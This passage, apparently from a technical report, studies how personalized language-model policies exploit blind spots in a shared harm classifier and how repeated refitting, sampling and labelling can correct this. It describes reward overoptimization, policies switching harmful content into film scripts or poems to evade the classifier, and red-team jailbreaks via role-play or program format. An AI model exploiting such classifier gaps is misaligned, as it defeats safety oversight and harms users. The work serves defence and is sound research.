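1. Developers choose a set of users and prompts and draw responses from those users' current personal policies.
2. People, or a judge that played no part in training, label each response for harm without seeing its score from $\hat c$.
3. Developers add the new labels to all the earlier ones.
4. They retrain the classifier on the combined data, starting from the same checkpoint as in the previous round.
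5. They test the new classifier on held-out responses from every round so far.
6. They optimize every personal policy again under the new classifier, which also means finding a new multiplier $\lambda_u$ for each user.

The labels have to be independent of $\hat c$. If the old classifier supplied them, a harmful response with a score of −2 would enter the new data as "safe", and refitting would reinforce the error.

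Sharing the classifier makes each label more useful. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 users have policies that reach the same blind spot. If each user had a separate classifier, developers would have to find and label the error 100 times. With a shared one, labels from a single user's responses can correct the error for the other 99, and for anyone with similar tastes who joins later. Labeling mistakes also spread this way, so if annotators wrongly label a harmless style as harmful, everyone who likes that style will stop getting it.

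### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refitting of a reward model. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions for simulating human feedback. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold model, labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

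In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence, with every method of combining the data. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold scores moved apart again once the policy was far from its starting point.

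Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the data. Training on all the labels so far worked best, followed by training on an equal-sized sample from every round, which did slightly better than training on only the newest labels. By the fourth round, using all the labels meant training on four times as much data, so much of the advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its coverage of old errors.

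Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data. With the small reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the result of keeping all the data. For harm, the equivalent of taking the lowest reward score would be to take the highest harm score from any round's classifier.

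Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option. When rounds continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, as the policy narrowed to a few kinds of response. A better reward model cannot easily improve a policy that no longer samples good alternatives. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies improved scores on average, but did not fix the most overoptimized runs.

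This suggests discarding a personal policy that has exploited the classifier and optimizing a new one from the reference policy. Systems that personalize at decoding time already do this because they keep the model's weights fixed.

The experiment used one reward and small models, and the gold model's labels contained no human disagreement. It also refitted the score that the policy was maximizing, whereas refitting in the combined problem corrects only the constraint. Each user's reward stays the same, so optimizing it keeps pushing the policy towards any harmful outputs that the classifier still misses.

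### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a new harm classifier, which they call a cost model, in each of three rounds, using responses from the latest policy. Human annotators labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses on a fixed evaluation set as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

Refitting was only one of the changes between rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. They also adjusted the mix of other prompts and tightened the limit on average harm. No comparison run kept the first cost model throughout, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from refitting.

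The cost models' accuracy on test data didn't improve along with the policy:

| Cost model | Correct side of the safety boundary | More harmful response ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.62% | 74.47% |
| Round 2 | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| Round 3 | 85.88% | 74.17% |
| Trained on all rounds | 85.83% | 70.44% |

The rate of wrong safety verdicts more than tripled between the first and second rounds, probably because later responses were harder to judge. The original model often gave plainly harmful answers, and training removed many of these. Red-teaming then exposed failures such as refusals that contained harmful content. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the model from the first round declined to answer but named several weapons while explaining why. Red-teaming also succeeded with requests for role-play, for the advantages of something harmful, or for an answer in a fixed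 format such as a computer program.

Accuracy also combines missed harm with false alarms, and the test data changed each round, so the drop doesn't show that blind spots grew. Scoring every round's data with every round's classifier would be more informative. The old classifier's misses on new responses would show what the policies had learned to exploit. Forgetting would appear as harm in old responses that earlier classifiers caught but the new one misses.

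Safe RLHF used each round's policy as the reference policy for the next round, so the KL penalty no longer limited the total distance from the original model. This could be dangerous with personal rewards. In the earlier three-response example, a user whose reward favours the harmful response C by 4 points gets it 0.8% of the time after one round with $\beta = 2$. If refitting misses the error and the reference policy moves each time, the share rises to 5.4% after two rounds and 30% after three. Three rounds at $\beta = 2$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.67$.

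*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If noisy labels distort one round's policy and that policy becomes the reference for the next round, the distortion carries over and can grow.

### Finding a rare blind spot

Refitting can correct only the errors that appear in the sample. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has a policy that reaches a certain blind spot, and that all of this user's responses to the test prompts fall in it. The chance of finding the blind spot with one response from each of $n$ random users is

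$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

This is 63% for 1,000 users and reaches 95% at about 3,000. If an affected policy gives the harmful response only 5.4% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 55,000 users.

For a fixed number of labels, sampling many users is better than sampling a few users repeatedly. Sampling ten responses from each of 300 users would find the blind spot in the first example only 26% of the time. Once developers find one case, though, they should draw many more responses from the same policy, because a single label is weak evidence for changing the classifier.

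Random sampling requires no theory about where the errors are, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how common harm is. But it is expensive, and there are three obvious ways to choose responses more selectively.

Developers can sample by reward direction, choosing users with extreme weights on the shared features. For example, among 100,000 users, the 100 with the strongest taste for thoroughness might reach the blind spot. With ten features, sampling the ten most extreme users at each end of every feature takes 200 labels and is certain to find it. But this would miss a blind spot that only users with moderate tastes reach, or one that depends on a quality the features don't describe.

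Annotators could also label responses on which several classifiers disagree. Suppose that 1% of all responses cause strong disagreement and that these include 60% of the responses in the blind spot. About 6% of the disputed responses are then in the blind spot, so labeling 49 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one. If the classifiers agree on the other 40% of the blind spot, labeling more disputed responses won't find those.

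*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports a successful use of disagreement between reward models. Its method searches for responses that get a high reward but on which the models disagree, and treats them as probably bad. It then adds about 1,000 pairs to the training data and retrains from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

Developers can also choose responses that optimization has made much more likely, using the ratio

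$$\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, this ratio is about 760 for the harmful response C and 0.25 for the ordinary response A, although the classifier gives both the same score. The ratio doesn't depend on disagreement between classifiers, so it can flag errors that they share. It is also high for harmless responses in a rare style that a user likes. It works poorly for finding harmful responses that were already common, because a response that the reference policy gives one time in five can become at most five times as likely.

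These figures come from simplified examples, and real errors could favour a different method. Since each method misses different cases, a sensible plan would use part of the labelling budget on random users and divide the rest among the selective methods. Developers should estimate overall harm from the random sample, or weight each selected response by the inverse of its chance of selection, because searching for harm would otherwise make it look more common than it is.

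### When repeated refitting settles

Refitting the classifier changes the policies trained with it, which then produce different text. Research on performative prediction covers such loops, in which a model affects the data that developers later use to retrain it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved that these loops converge under certain conditions.

Let $\theta_t$ be the classifier's parameters in round $t$, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ be the distribution of labelled responses $z$ from policies optimized against that classifier. Refitting on the newest data gives

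$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. A classifier is performatively stable if refitting it on the responses that result from its own use returns the same classifier. The theorem says that the distance to a unique stable classifier shrinks in every round by at least the factor

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}$$

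provided that this factor is below 1. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. With a factor of 0.5, five rounds remove at least 97% of the initial distance. With a factor of 0.9, the guarantee after five rounds is only 41%.

Strong optimization makes $\varepsilon$ large. Raising a response's harm score by 1 point divides its odds by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 1.6 for $\beta = 2$ and 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$. A filter can be even worse, since a tiny change that moves a score across zero can cut a response's share from 76% to nothing. Wolf and colleagues point out that small changes in a reward model can greatly change the best policy, so the theorem generally doesn't guarantee that their procedure settles. The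 loss of a large neural network also lacks the minimum curvature that the theorem requires.

When the condition fails, refitting can cycle. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Each refit predicts the previous outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

A harm classifier could also get stuck in a cycle if developers retrained it on only the newest labels. Suppose a user likes dangerous instructions written as a film script, with poems a close second. Annotators label the scripts, the next classifier blocks them, and the policy switches to poems. Developers then train another classifier on data that includes harmful poems but no harmful scripts, so scripts may pass again. Keeping both sets of labels breaks this cycle, as long as the classifier has enough capacity to learn both.

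Keeping older data has theoretical support. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that, under somewhat different assumptions, training on an equal mix of the last two rounds can settle even when the corresponding factor is as high as 1.15. This is a modest extension, and they did not obtain a better guarantee by averaging more rounds.

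Even without forgetting, refitting may have to correct errors one at a time. If a single policy can find 20 blind spots but exploits only one until it is fixed, closing them all could take 20 rounds. Many personal policies could find all 20 in the first round, because their different rewards lead them to different blind spots. This diversity makes a shared classifier risky, but it would also speed up refitting, provided that the sample includes the affected users.

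Refitting can converge to an unsafe classifier. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between a stable classifier and the best one, but the bound is loose when the data shifts easily. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible parameters whenever the factor $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is between one half and 1. The usual rule, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), is to stop refitting when the parameters stop changing. Developers who follow this rule could therefore stop at a bad classifier, so they also need to check that harm is low in a fresh, independently labelled sample.

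Refitting can even strengthen the errors that a policy exploits. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) call this "alignment collapse" in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the policy first approached the true optimum and then drifted away, although the reward model was updated at each of 4,000 iterations. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true goal. The network trained on only the 50 most recent examples, which may partly explain why the result looks worse than that of Wolf and colleagues.

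Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that accounts for how a response will change the next reward model. The practical version uses the change in a response's score from the last refit. For harm, developers could add that change to the new score, because a score that has just risen may not have risen far enough. If refitting raised the score of harmful scripts from −2 to −0.5, they would still pass a filter with a threshold of zero, but adding the change of 1.5 gives +1 and blocks them. The correction assumes small updates, so it applies less well to a classifier that developers retrain fully each time.

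In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the practical correction for rewards beat ordinary refitting in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. A version that used the true preferences won 63%. The test had no run without refitting, so it doesn't show whether ordinary refitting did more harm than good.

The policy itself can become unstable when it supplies both the new data and the next reference policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that aggressive updates can then make the policy oscillate endlessly if preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If preferences have a strong, consistent order, the policy can instead collapse onto a few responses. Cycles can occur in harm rankings pooled from people who disagree, but not in "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Chen and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee stability.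 The risk of instability comes from combining aggressive updates with samples drawn mostly from the latest policy, which is another reason to keep a fixed reference policy and some older data.

### Forgetting and disputed labels

A refitted classifier can misjudge old examples even when their labels are still in its training data. Twenty examples of a rare blind spot have little influence among 100,000 others, particularly if later rounds add many harmless responses in a similar style. Developers can give rare examples more weight and keep a permanent test for every blind spot they have found. They can then reject a new classifier that fails one of these tests, even if its average accuracy has improved.

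A few new labels can also have too much influence. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, the first of which is the best. The data compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison, and if it wins, the usual loss scores it infinitely higher than the first. Safe RLHF limited such extremes in its later rounds by adding 0.01 times the squared score to the loss. For an isolated response with one safety label, that penalty alone would keep the score within about 2.8 points of zero.

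Zhu and colleagues' remedy gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, so that comparisons with little data have almost no effect. That would be a poor choice for newly discovered blind spots, where the few surprising labels are the reason for refitting. Collecting more labels for the same kind of response would be better.

This is expensive when annotators disagree. If each annotator independently recognizes a certain kind of harm 70% of the time, a majority of five misses it 16% of the time, and it takes 15 annotators to reduce this to 5%. More votes don't help if most annotators misjudge the response in the same way, or if they disagree about what should count as harmful. In the second case, a refit would impose the majority's view on every user, so developers should settle the definition of harm before collecting more labels.

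### Privacy

Responses from a personal policy can reveal personal details about its user even without a name attached. An annotator may learn of someone's gambling problem or religion from a reply adapted to it. The users whose responses are most informative for refitting the classifier often have the rarest tastes, which also makes them the easiest to identify.

Developers can reduce this risk by giving the policies a fixed set of test prompts instead of using real conversations. They can also invent weight vectors that cover the range of tastes without copying any individual's. But test prompts may omit the situations in which a blind spot appears, and invented vectors may not combine tastes the way real users do. Removing personal details also makes it harder to recognize harm that depends on the reader, such as encouragement to gamble. For those cases, users could consent to share some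 conversations with a small group of trained annotators.

### Harm between rounds

While developers collect labels, users continue to receive harmful responses. Suppose a service has a million users, one in 1,000 has a policy that reaches a blind spot in the classifier, and each of those users asks one relevant question a day. If their policies answer harmfully 76% of the time, the service gives 760 harmful answers a day, or about 23,000 before a monthly refit and 5,300 before a weekly one. A round with only 1,000 random labels also has a 47% chance of missing the blind spot, in which case the harm continues into the next round.

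Frequent refitting takes a lot of computation. Each of Wolf and colleagues' four-round runs took about 35 hours on one processor, with a policy far smaller than any commercial model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes full retraining at every step of policy training as computationally prohibitive, and instead feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model and trains a small added component. A similar method might keep a harm classifier closer to the current policies between full refits, but somebody would still have to label the harm the classifier has never recognized.

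Refitting the classifier protects all users immediately if it filters responses at decoding time. If it was used only to train the policies, each personal policy remains unsafe until developers optimize it again. In the meantime, they could filter its responses with the new classifier or return affected users to the reference policy.

Developers can avoid much of this harm by running the early rounds before release, as in the experiments above. They can then release new policies to a small group first. In the example, 1% of users is 10,000 people, about 10 of whom would reach the blind spot. Labelling one response to a relevant prompt from each of the 10,000 would give a more than 99.9% chance of finding the blind spot, while the other 99% of users kept their earlier policies.
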